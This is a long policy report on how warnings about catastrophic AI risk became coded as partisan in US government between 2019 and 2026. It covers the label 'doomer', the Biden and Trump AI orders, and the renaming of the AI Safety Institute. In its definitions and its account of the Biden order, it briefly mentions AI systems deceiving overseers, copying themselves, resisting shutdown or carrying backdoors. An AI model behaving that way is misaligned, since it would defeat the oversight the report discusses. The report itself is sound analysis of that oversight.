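# How AI catastrophe warnings became partisan in US security policy, and what that costs officials who raise them

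## What partisan coding means, and which officials it affects

In American politics, a person's view of the dangers of advanced AI has recently become a clue to their party, though the connection has not held steady. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). By May 2026 the same administration was discussing a government review of new AI models. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing them only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Four months later, President Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a "hoax" and accused Democrats of stoking the panic, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026).

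Partisan coding is the process by which holding a view on an issue comes to count as evidence of party loyalty. It is a particular problem for government officials whose job is to judge what AI systems might do, because colleagues may hear their warnings as declarations of allegiance rather than technical judgements. Those colleagues may then never check the warnings, and the officials may be penalised for speaking whether or not the warnings were right.

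### The basic terms

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes deaths or disruption on a very large scale, through misuse or its own behaviour. A terrorist group could misuse AI to design a biological weapon, for example, or a hacker could use it to cripple a power grid. An AI system could also become dangerous through its own behaviour if it deceives the people overseeing it, copies itself elsewhere or resists being shut down. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls "doom" a catch-all for these risks.

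Researchers are not much more careful with these terms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that well-known papers use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms, and proposes keeping "existential" for human extinction. The distinction is useful in government because an official can think extinction far-fetched and still plan for a catastrophe that falls far short of it, such as an attack that shuts down hospitals and banks across the country.

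Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not cause humanity as a whole to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) hacked outside companies during 2026, but a break-in is not a loss of control in this sense if the operators can still shut the agent down.

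Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* describes superintelligence as machines that outthink the best human minds in nearly every field. The word has had a second meaning in Washington since September 2026, when the Trump administration adopted "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in general.

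Accelerationists think AI should be developed and adopted as fast as possible, with few restrictions. Hausenloy (2025), surveying the factions around the White House, puts the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen in this group, along with companies such as Meta and Nvidia. Accelerationists believe that exaggerated fears held back nuclear power in the late twentieth century, and they see warnings about AI as the same kind of argument. Andreessen also calls the idea of AI killing humanity a "category error", arguing that AI is only mathematics and code running on computers.

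Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Some of its members and donors work on AI risk, but the movement also has other causes, such as animal welfare, and many people who fear an AI catastrophe have no connection to it.

### Where "doomer" came from

"Doomer" is a usually dismissive name for someone who thinks AI may cause a catastrophe. The word is older than the dispute about AI. Wiktionary first defines it as a person who believes that oil depletion will inevitably lead to economic collapse and then mass death. In its earliest quotation, from 2009, others apply the word to people who predict famine and war. Hemenway (2010) wrote in *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism* that many in the peak-oil community "chafe at the label", but conceded that a lot of them did have an apocalyptic bent. An internet meme later made the word the name of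 a personality type as well.

The word "doomer" reached headlines about AI in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Altman Dismissal Crisis as Result of Culture War*, The Economist explained the episode as a split between "boomers", who stressed the promise of AI, and "doomers", who believed that AI could threaten humanity's existence if its development went unchecked. That definition describes a fairly broad belief. But the same week, *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) described Andreessen as furious at a doomer "movement", so the word was already being used for a group of people.

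"Doomer" has never referred to a precise belief. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has said 10% to 20%, but has also said that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Roman Yampolskiy, another AI safety scientist, says 99.99%. All three are "doomers" in ordinary usage, although someone who puts the odds at 10% thinks humanity has a 90% chance of surviving. The word's older oil-age sense, in which collapse is inevitable, fits hardly any of them, since most want someone to try to prevent it.

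By 2026 the meaning of "doomer" had broadened further. *The End of the AI Binary* (Frazier, 2026) defined doomers as those who "demand extensive testing of AI models prior to their general release". By that definition, Hassett's remark about drug approval would have made him a doomer.

The post *Some reasons to not say doomer* gave an early account of what such a label does. Its writer had assumed that "doomer" meant someone who put the chance of disaster above 80%, but found that people at a party understood it differently. The writer's larger objection was that the word turns a belief into an identity. Someone who says "Given the arguments and evidence I have, I believe X" can later revise that position, but "doomer" makes it a fact about the person, and people rarely argue well about who they are. The writer allowed that many who used the word meant no harm and just wanted a short term.

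David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto adviser, used the word "doomer" in both ways within three months. In August 2025 he was arguing against the view itself, and Fortune's *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (2025) reported why he thought humans were still in control of AI. By November he was blaming public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). Critics could answer the August argument by disputing how much control humans have, but the November charge was about their motives. It was also partisan, because Sacks included former Biden officials in the funded network he described.

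### Disagreement between parties, and coding

Parties can disagree about AI without partisan coding. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) used surveys from 2022 and 2023 to compare the policy preferences of Democrats and Republicans in local government. It scored party as 0 for Democrats, 1 for independents and others, and 2 for Republicans, then estimated how support for each policy changed with that score. As the score rose, support fell for rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair (a coefficient of −0.307) and for checking hiring software for bias (−0.386). Chance is unlikely to explain either result.

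This is a familiar kind of partisan disagreement, since Republicans tend to like regulation less. The questions were about proposed regulations, most of them for everyday harms, so the results do not show that Republicans worried less about catastrophe. They also do not show that anyone treated support for a safety rule as a sign of disloyalty.

Partisan coding happens when listeners infer a person's party from that person's view of a danger. It may begin when members of two parties come to differ, on average, about the danger, and listeners notice. Their guesses about party then affect whom they trust, invite or promote. People who hold the view but belong to the "wrong" party become careful about saying so. Those who still voice it then look more politically uniform than those who privately hold it, and guessing party from the view seems more reliable than before. This account is reasoning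 about how coding could sustain itself, and the last step in particular needs evidence. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) had already raised the general worry, warning that arguments about AI's threat to humanity could become "tightly linked with one or more political ideologies", as had happened with climate change, and that the quality of discussion would suffer.

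In October 2026, Trump wrote that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" instead of "Super Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", according to Salon's *Tech leaders embrace Trump's "super intelligence" as he calls critics "the enemy"* (2026). This loyalty test has almost no policy content, because saying "artificial intelligence" doesn't commit anyone to a position on testing or regulation. It is hard to know how seriously to take the threat, since the White House's own site was still at ai.gov.

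### Three signs of coding

If concern about an AI catastrophe has become coded as partisan, three things should be visible. The concern should predict a person's party. Voicing it should become more or less risky when the administration changes. And opponents should label the people who hold the view instead of arguing against it.

Public figures offer mixed evidence on whether concern about AI predicts party. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, warned of catastrophe, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence. On the right, Tucker Carlson has called AI a threat to human civilisation and asked why people should not "just blow up the data centers". Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, describe AI safety as a bipartisan concern and quote a Democratic donor, himself an investor in an AI company, who calls effective altruists' claims about it "bullshit".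 Surveys are needed to establish how closely concern follows party among ordinary people. Even a weak link could do damage inside government, because people who hear a warning act on what they believe about the link, and they may be wrong.

The penalty for speaking is harder to test. Days before leaving office in January 2025, Sullivan said that the next few years would decide "whether artificial intelligence leads to catastrophe". Vance's Paris speech came the following month. An official who repeated Sullivan's sentence that spring would have been contradicting the White House. Every administration dislikes that on any subject, so a penalty for it would be weak evidence of partisan coding. Better evidence would be a technical finding that took no side on policy but caused its author no trouble under one president and harmed the author under the next. Hassett, a Trump appointee, called publicly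 for proof of safety in May 2026, which suggests that the penalty may depend on who is speaking and when as much as on which party holds the White House.

Elon Musk has put the risk of extinction from AI as high as 20%, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Both men called in September 2026 for AI development to slow down. Yet Curi and Caputo report that Trump's allies chose Amodei as the face of "doomerism", and that a memo by one of the president's political advisers, circulated in the White House that month, tied him to effective altruism. The adviser wrote that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline", and also brought up shrimp, veganism and abortion. Since the two men's stated views are so close, the difference in treatment must come largely from something else. Party may be one reason, as Curi and Caputo's sources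 say that Amodei's politics made him an easy foil. But he had also fallen out badly with the administration earlier in the year, which would have made him a target in any case. Some opponents do argue with the view itself, as Andreessen did with his "category error" and Sacks did in August 2025, so the partisan coding is a matter of degree.

### The officials and where they work

Amodei and Musk run companies and can withstand having enemies. Four kinds of government employee are more vulnerable, and the rules for dismissing them differ.

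- A career official is a civil servant hired on merit who stays when the administration changes, and who may therefore have to brief both Sullivan's colleagues and Vance's.
- A political appointee is an official whom an administration chooses and can remove.
- A military officer also serves under successive presidents, but depends on superiors' evaluations and on promotion boards to advance.
- An intelligence analyst, usually a career official too, writes assessments for policymakers under professional standards that require independence from politics.

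They meet the question of catastrophic AI risk in four main places.

- The US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, when the administration took "safety" out of its name.
- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on science; its director, Michael Kratsios, has complained that international efforts to govern AI "maintain a general atmosphere of fear", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.
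- The National Security Council brings together foreign, military and intelligence policy for the president.
- The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office promotes the use of AI across the armed forces.

These bodies do not share one outlook, even under one president. When the White House was weighing a review of new models in May 2026, its economic and technology advisers worried about complicating the release of AI products, while national security officials worried about a major AI-enabled cyberattack, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Because officials' concerns followed their jobs, the same warning could be welcomed in one office and met with impatience in another, and its reception could change quickly. In September 2026, when a researcher leaving Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone, senior scientists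 at rival companies backed him and a top Pentagon official publicly rejected the claim, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

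## How catastrophic AI risk came to be linked with one party, 2019 to 2024

In 2019 the two parties mostly cooperated on AI policy. By 2024 Republicans were campaigning against President Biden's executive order on AI, which contained the main federal measures on catastrophic risk. They objected mainly to the powers Biden had used and to the other causes the order included. Some Republicans continued to propose rules on catastrophic risk, and some of the sharpest criticism of "doomers" came from people who did not oppose Biden.

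### The bipartisan start

Members of the House formed an AI caucus in 2017, and senators formed one in 2019. Congress also created a National Security Commission on AI in the defence law it passed in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and senior members of both parties in Congress chose most of the commissioners. The commission's final report, in March 2021, was mainly about staying ahead of China, but the commissioners also urged the government to affirm that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

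President Trump's first AI order, in February 2019, was mostly about American leadership and removing barriers to the use of AI. But Trump also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that would later house AISI, to plan for technical standards to support reliable and trustworthy systems. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act became law on 1 January 2021, according to statutory notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. Congress used the act to ask NIST for a framework to help organisations manage AI's risks. The framework was voluntary, which made it easy for both parties to support.

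This agreement did not amount to a shared view of catastrophic risk. Hardly anyone in Congress yet had to say whether an AI system might escape human control, or what companies should have to do about it. Still, the word "safety" did not deter Republicans. Axios wrote in February 2025 that they had once been "game" to make safety a key part of the discussion.

### Partisan triggers and subsystem shopping

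Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, explain why such agreement forms and why it may not last. A new issue has no settled party positions or established lobby, and advocates can describe it in several ways. The parties can cooperate until a partisan trigger, meaning something about the debate, brings out an existing division between them. The researchers name four such triggers.

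- The problem definition is what advocates say is wrong. Legislators from both parties would act against secretive algorithms, but they split when the complaint was racial bias.
- The policy tool is the proposed remedy. Republicans accepted a duty to notify people that software was judging them more readily than a duty to report statistics on race.
- The stakeholders are the groups that take part. Academic witnesses could help keep both parties on board, while a contest between an industry and civil rights groups tended to become a contest between parties.
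- The placement of an issue in an existing policy field, or "subsystem", determines which old disputes it inherits. Policing, insurance and education each have their own established groups and favourite remedies.

AI can belong to many fields, so advocates can look for the one where their proposal will meet the least resistance. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". It resembles venue shopping, in which advocates choose which institution will decide, such as a court instead of a legislature, but here they choose what the proposal is understood to be about.

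One example is a 2019 Idaho law on software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The bill, sponsored by a Republican legislator, originally required proof that the software was free of bias. One opponent denied that the bias existed, and another called it theoretical. The sponsor dropped the requirement and argued instead for letting the public see inside the "black box". A civil liberties advocate's account of a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions also helped turn the criminal justice bill into one about government software in general. The legislature passed it unanimously. The powerful bail insurance industry, which stood to lose business if courts used the software to release more people, also supported the bill.

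In 2021, Colorado passed a bill on AI in insurance pricing on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations opposed it, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The next year, six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition in schools and policing, and several Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for it. The facial recognition law was the stricter of the two, so strictness alone can't explain the votes.

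The researchers had also surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. They emailed 7,355 legislators and received responses from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. No office in California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, responded.

| View in the survey by Jacobson and colleagues | Democrats | Republicans |
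|---|---:|---:|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |

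Overall, 65% preferred to start regulating AI immediately rather than wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely to support giving government more capacity and expertise in AI. So legislators who shared a general worry about AI could still disagree about who should deal with it. The researchers suspect that some early cooperation was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accepted weak rules as a first step and Republicans accepted them to avoid stronger ones.

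The large party gaps in this survey are more reliable than the apparent agreements. The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a rough calculation suggests that a gap of up to 18 points could be due to chance, and the survey would probably have missed a real difference of 10 points. The researchers acknowledge that their case studies cover only laws that passed, which excludes any bill that died because of a partisan trigger.

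More importantly, the researchers did not report asking about catastrophic risk, and none of their cases concerned it. They also revised the paper in August 2025, when the change they wanted to explain was already visible in Washington. Their triggers are still a good guide to how catastrophic risk became a partisan issue, but applying them this way is an interpretation, because the researchers did not study those events.

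### Safety and equity in the Biden order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. In its opening lines (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023), he warned that irresponsible use of AI could worsen "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation", put people out of work, stifle competition and endanger national security. He then set out eight principles, including that AI must be safe and secure and that AI policy must advance equity and civil rights. Under the equity principle, he cited one of his earlier orders, on racial equity.

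The parts about catastrophe were narrower and more technical. Biden defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general-purpose AI model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Such a model could, for example, help people without expertise make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade "human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation", which is close to what this report means by loss of control.

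An official studying how a model might deceive its overseers was now working under the same order as a colleague studying biased benefits software. Anyone who opposed the equity provisions could promise to repeal the whole order, which would also end the deception work. Jacobson and colleagues found that racial equity was the kind of problem most likely to divide legislators, so covering both subjects in one order risked making catastrophic risk a partisan issue.

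The administration had reasons for addressing catastrophic risks and everyday harms in the same order. In a London speech two days after Biden signed it, Vice President Kamala Harris argued that the word "existential" should cover more than the survival of the species. She suggested that an elderly man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm also faces an existential threat. Many of Biden's supporters cared more about such harms than about a hypothetical AI takeover, and an order limited to catastrophic risks would have offered them little.

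An existing dispute over misinformation and censorship also became linked to Biden's AI-safety order, though more loosely. At a rally in late 2023, Trump promised to repeal the order and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. But according to Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI-safety order* (2024), the order did not address social media moderation, apart from encouraging watermarks and standards for AI-generated content.

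### The fight over compulsory reports

Biden's measures on catastrophic risk relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the federal government broad powers over private companies. He directed the Commerce Department to require any company developing a dual-use foundation model to report its training plans and how it was protecting the model from theft. The company also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people look for dangerous behaviour, including any sign that the model could copy itself.

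Until the government wrote a better definition, the rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The biological threshold was lower because of the worry that even a fairly small model of this kind might help someone design a weapon. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. Companies did not need a licence, and these duties did not require them to stop developing a model that did badly in a test.

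Conservatives attacked the legal power behind the reports. Two weeks after the order, Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Launches FOIA Investigation of Biden Overreach on AI* (2023) announced that the group's foundation had filed records requests to find out why Biden had invoked emergency powers, and called AI "a reality, not an emergency". Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) quoted Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, as saying "There's not a national emergency". Rounds was one of the two Democrats and two Republicans who led the Senate's work on AI recommendations, so he did not oppose AI policy in general.

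The complaint about an emergency was only partly accurate. Biden did not declare a national emergency over AI, and he justified the reports by the needs of national defence and critical infrastructure. In the next part of the order, he did rely on an emergency to support rules for cloud-computing companies, but it was one that President Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. The critics had a stronger case when they argued that Biden was stretching an old law to cover a new subject without asking Congress.

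This looks like a dispute about the policy tool. In the legislators' survey, 45% would have supported requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, and the parties did not differ significantly. Divyansh Kaushik, a technology policy analyst, told Defense One that Biden's order was largely about "information gathering" and that many people would agree with its details. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble those in Biden's, though Trump's made oversight of advanced models voluntary.

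### Lobbyists, funders and the choice of agency

AI developers were poor lobbyists when the states passed their early AI laws. In Colorado's debate on facial recognition, only one company that made the technology sent a witness to oppose the bill. Jacobson and colleagues expected this to change, and at the federal level it did. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta that also included Nvidia, Andreessen's venture capital firm and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Republicans were likely to be receptive to such a campaign, since Republican legislators in the survey ranked private companies much higher than Democratic legislators did among the groups worth hearing on AI.

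Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by advanced AI and called for regulation. A year later, as co-chair of the House AI task force, he told Politico that fear was not enough to justify legislation, and that he "would need to know what is the threat or the harm".

Advocates of rules for advanced AI also had powerful allies, and both parties were suspicious of them. In December 2023 Republicans and Democrats on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST to complain that it was planning research grants for AISI without announcing a competition. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that one possible recipient was RAND, a research organisation with links to effective altruism. The involvement of effective altruist organisations was already causing trouble, but this complaint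 did not divide the parties.

Harris had announced AISI in her London speech, and the administration put it inside NIST, a fairly neutral agency whose scientists are known for careful measurement and have little enforcement power. In terms of subsystem shopping, this was a sensible choice, since few voters have strong feelings about technical standards. But AISI existed at the president's direction, as NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* states, and Congress never passed a law to establish it. The next administration could therefore rename it in 2025 without a vote.

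In October 2024 Biden tied catastrophic AI risk more closely to national security. His memorandum on AI, NSM-25, made AISI the government's main contact with AI companies for voluntary testing of their most advanced models. It assigned testing for cyber threats to the National Security Agency and for nuclear threats to the Energy Department. A companion framework barred agencies from using AI to remove human control over decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

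The memorandum was a better place to seek Republican support, because the testing was voluntary and the dangers were familiar military ones. But Biden signed it twelve days before the presidential election, and he did not separate it from his earlier order. In January 2025 he cited the two together in another order on AI (Federal Register 2025).

### The 2024 Republican platform

The Republican National Committee's executive committee voted for a new party platform on 8 July 2024, and convention delegates approved it a week later, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. In it, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" executive order on AI, which they wrote "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". They promised instead to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

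These sentences do not address whether AI could cause a catastrophe. "Radical Leftwing ideas" describes the equity provisions better than the tests for biological weapons, and "Free Speech" recalls Trump's promise about censorship. This is only an interpretation, because the Republican National Committee did not explain to Defense One what it objected to. Whatever the drafters meant, repealing the whole order would also end the reports on dangerous models.

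The pressure to make the order partisan probably came from Republican leaders rather than their voters, since the leaders promised to repeal an order whose safety provisions those voters liked. In an Ipsos poll in autumn 2023, more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans supported many of the order's initiatives, including tests that AI systems were safe and secure. The main exceptions among Republicans were measures such as easing immigration for skilled workers, which 39% supported.

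Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, blamed Biden, telling Defense One that such a large unilateral order had "quickly politicized this issue" and stalled bipartisan work in Congress. The timing partly supports him, since the organised conservative attack followed the order. But Congress had passed no major AI regulation before October 2023 either, and there is no way to know whether it would have done so without the order. A simpler explanation than Thierer's or the four triggers is that an opposition party in an election year will usually promise to undo what the president has done, and Biden's AI order was one of his best-known acts on technology.

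### Politicians who did not fit

By 2024 several Republicans had proposed rules to prevent an AI catastrophe, so the issue was not wholly Democratic. In September 2023 Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri joined Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, in proposing that an independent body license developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Hawley, a firm ally of Trump, went further with this proposal than Biden did a month later.

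In April 2024, Republican senators Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas published a plan for "extreme" AI risks with the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King. They wanted federal oversight of models that might help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or carry out a major cyberattack. The plan covered only those dangers and left out the questions of bias and speech that had made Biden's order contentious. It did not become law, and Romney was about to leave the Senate, so it is better evidence of what individual Republicans believed than of what their party would accept.

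In California, the expected party positions were reversed. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, sponsored SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Elon Musk, who had endorsed Trump in July, said in August that California should probably pass it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, called it well-intentioned but ill informed. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, to veto the bill if it passed, and he vetoed it in September.

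Local interests explain part of this. California's Democrats represent the companies that the bill would have regulated, and Musk had warned about AI for years before he became a Republican ally. Still, these cases show that a politician's party was a poor guide to their position on catastrophic risk in 2024, even though the Biden administration had created all the institutions for dealing with it.

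### The stigma under Biden

Critics on the left objected to extinction warnings for a different reason. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied to an open letter, signed by thousands of people, that called for a pause in training powerful AI. They argued that imagined future dangers drew attention away from workers whom AI companies were exploiting and people whom existing systems were already harming. Brian Chen of the nonprofit Data & Society expressed the same priority when he defended Biden's order. "AI is harming people now," he told Defense One, citing workplaces, schools, housing and the border.

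This was a dispute about money and attention as well as evidence. Someone can think AI might cause a catastrophe and still believe a small agency should first test the systems already used to decide who gets a loan. Some critics also distrusted the people who warned of extinction, because so many of them had links to effective altruism. The movement's reputation had suffered badly when Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its best-known donors, went to prison for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange.

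The dispute reached AISI in March 2024. VentureBeat reported that NIST staff had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had helped develop a widely used method of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. Christiano had ties to effective altruism and to longtermism, the view that humanity's long-term future should be a priority. Some staff reportedly feared these ties would damage the institute's objectivity. One source also alleged that managers had rushed him through hiring without telling anyone.

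VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources who, it said, had direct knowledge of the situation. It asked Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, AISI's director Elizabeth Kelly and Christiano for comment, but printed no reply from any of them. The story describes threats to resign but names nobody who resigned. Raimondo did name Christiano head of AI safety on 16 April, and NIST's announcement did not mention any objection.

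Even if the sources were right about the mood at NIST, the staff may have had more than one reason for it. Kaushik told VentureBeat that he understood why scientists used to methodical measurement would be uneasy about a programme to evaluate "hypothetical risks". Someone could object to that kind of science without caring about Christiano's friends. Kaushik also called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers that Biden's order required, and pointed out that the order's deadlines required quick hiring.

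Other journalists were less careful. Within a week, The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* turned the story into a "mutiny" and called Christiano "a leading AI doomer" who put the odds of AI eradicating humanity at 50%. In a social media post reproduced in the article, his 50% estimate applied only after AI systems had reached human-level intelligence. The Daily Beast also listed other people and organisations with EA connections, and treated those connections as evidence of influence. When Christiano got the job, the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) listed "an AI 'doomer'" among the new members.

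"Doomer" was already a label for named people in government a year before Trump returned to office, but it did not yet mean "Democrat". Talking about catastrophe also did not always hurt an official's career. The Daily Beast complained that Lina Khan, Biden's choice to lead the Federal Trade Commission, had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 15%, and that Senator Chuck Schumer had asked experts at a Senate forum for their own figures. Khan kept her position, Christiano got his despite the reported revolt, and both had the support of the administration they served.

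## What the Trump administration said and changed in 2025

President Trump's second administration removed the word "safety" from much of federal AI policy in 2025, and its officials spoke scornfully of people who warned about AI. But it kept much of the technical work on dangerous models under other names. Most of the scorn was in speeches and social media posts, which are not binding, while the written instructions to agencies were more mixed. Officials had to read both to work out what was still acceptable to say.

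### The January orders

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did it through an order that cancelled a long list of Biden's actions. According to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, the AI order was item "ggg" on that list, or the 59th if the lettering runs in the usual way. The revocation was binding, because it ended the instruction to make companies report their safety tests. But it looks more like a kept campaign promise than a judgement on testing AI for biological weapons.

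Three days later Trump signed a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told his advisers and the heads of agencies to review everything the government had done under Biden's order. Where the law allowed, they were to suspend, revise or rescind anything that might conflict with the new policy or obstruct it. He also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

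This order also bound agencies, but it was vague. Trump did not explain whether testing a model for dangerous abilities counted as an obstacle to dominance. The only fault he warned against in AI systems was "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". AISI existed because Biden had asked for it, so its staff had reason to worry about the review, but the order did not require them to stop work.

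### Vance's speech in Paris

Vance made the administration's attitude clearer on 11 February, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Britain had hosted the first summit in the series in 2023 as the "AI Safety Summit". Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He promised to keep American AI the world's standard, avoid excessive regulation, keep AI free from ideological bias and protect workers.

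Vance made his remark about "hand-wringing about safety" in a passage on energy and manufacturing, where he argued that the countries that built power plants and chip factories would win the AI future. Near the end he added that this "doesn't mean, of course, that all concerns about safety go out the window". He also promised to protect American AI from theft and misuse, and to stop adversaries from acquiring AI that could "threaten all of our people". He therefore accepted that AI could be dangerous in the wrong hands, but he did not mention that people might lose control of it.

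Few listeners remembered the caveat. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance's speech as a "full-throated rejection" of Europe's cautious regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) reported a widening rift over AI between the United States, Europe and China. The United States then refused to sign the summit's declaration on responsible AI development.

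Axios reported that AISI's staff did not attend the summit because they were not invited. This is weak evidence on its own, since a government promoting deregulation had little use for its model testers there. But within about a week, reports followed that the administration planned to dismiss many of them. Axios could not tell whether they were targeted because of the subject they worked on or because, as recent hires, they were easy to fire. A former senior Commerce Department official told Axios that being "allergic" to the word "safety" might do little harm at first, but that the government would eventually know dangerously little about the most powerful models.

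### New words at NIST

In March, NIST gave members of AISI's consortium of outside organisations a new agreement that left out "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST expected of them. NIST asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias", according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a WIRED report. NIST also dropped a passage on tools for tracing the origin of digital content and labelling what AI has made.

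This was more than rhetoric because partners had to accept the document it appeared in. Still, the list of expected skills did not forbid any research, and the agreement applied to outside scientists, not federal employees. In April, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists as well. She noted that NIST had long guarded its reputation for being apolitical.

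On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His reason, given in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), was that censorship and regulation had gone on for too long "under the guise of national security". He said these standards would no longer limit innovators.

Lutnick's complaint does not fit AISI well. The institute had tested models by agreement with the companies and had no power to regulate or censor anyone. According to Fortune (2025), Lutnick had praised NIST's AI work at his confirmation hearing a few months earlier and called its scientists some of the greatest in the world. He may have meant the Biden administration's AI policy as a whole. Either way, he was accusing the people who did this work under Biden of using national security as a pretext.

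The duties he gave CAISI were much closer to AISI's old ones. The centre would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for dangers to national security. It would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also check foreign systems for covert behaviour, including backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to gain access or control.

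Observers who cared about AI risk disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that wants safeguards on AI, MacKenzie described the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in an opinion article, took the new name as a sign that innovation, speed and global competition now came before reducing long-term risks. MacKenzie was right about most of the tests, but Carvao's reading fits the phrase "demonstrable risks" better, because a loss of control is hard to demonstrate before it happens.

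Lawmakers from both parties had backed a bill to rename AISI before Lutnick's announcement. In February 2025, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte planned to reintroduce it. His proposed name, the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, also left out "safety".

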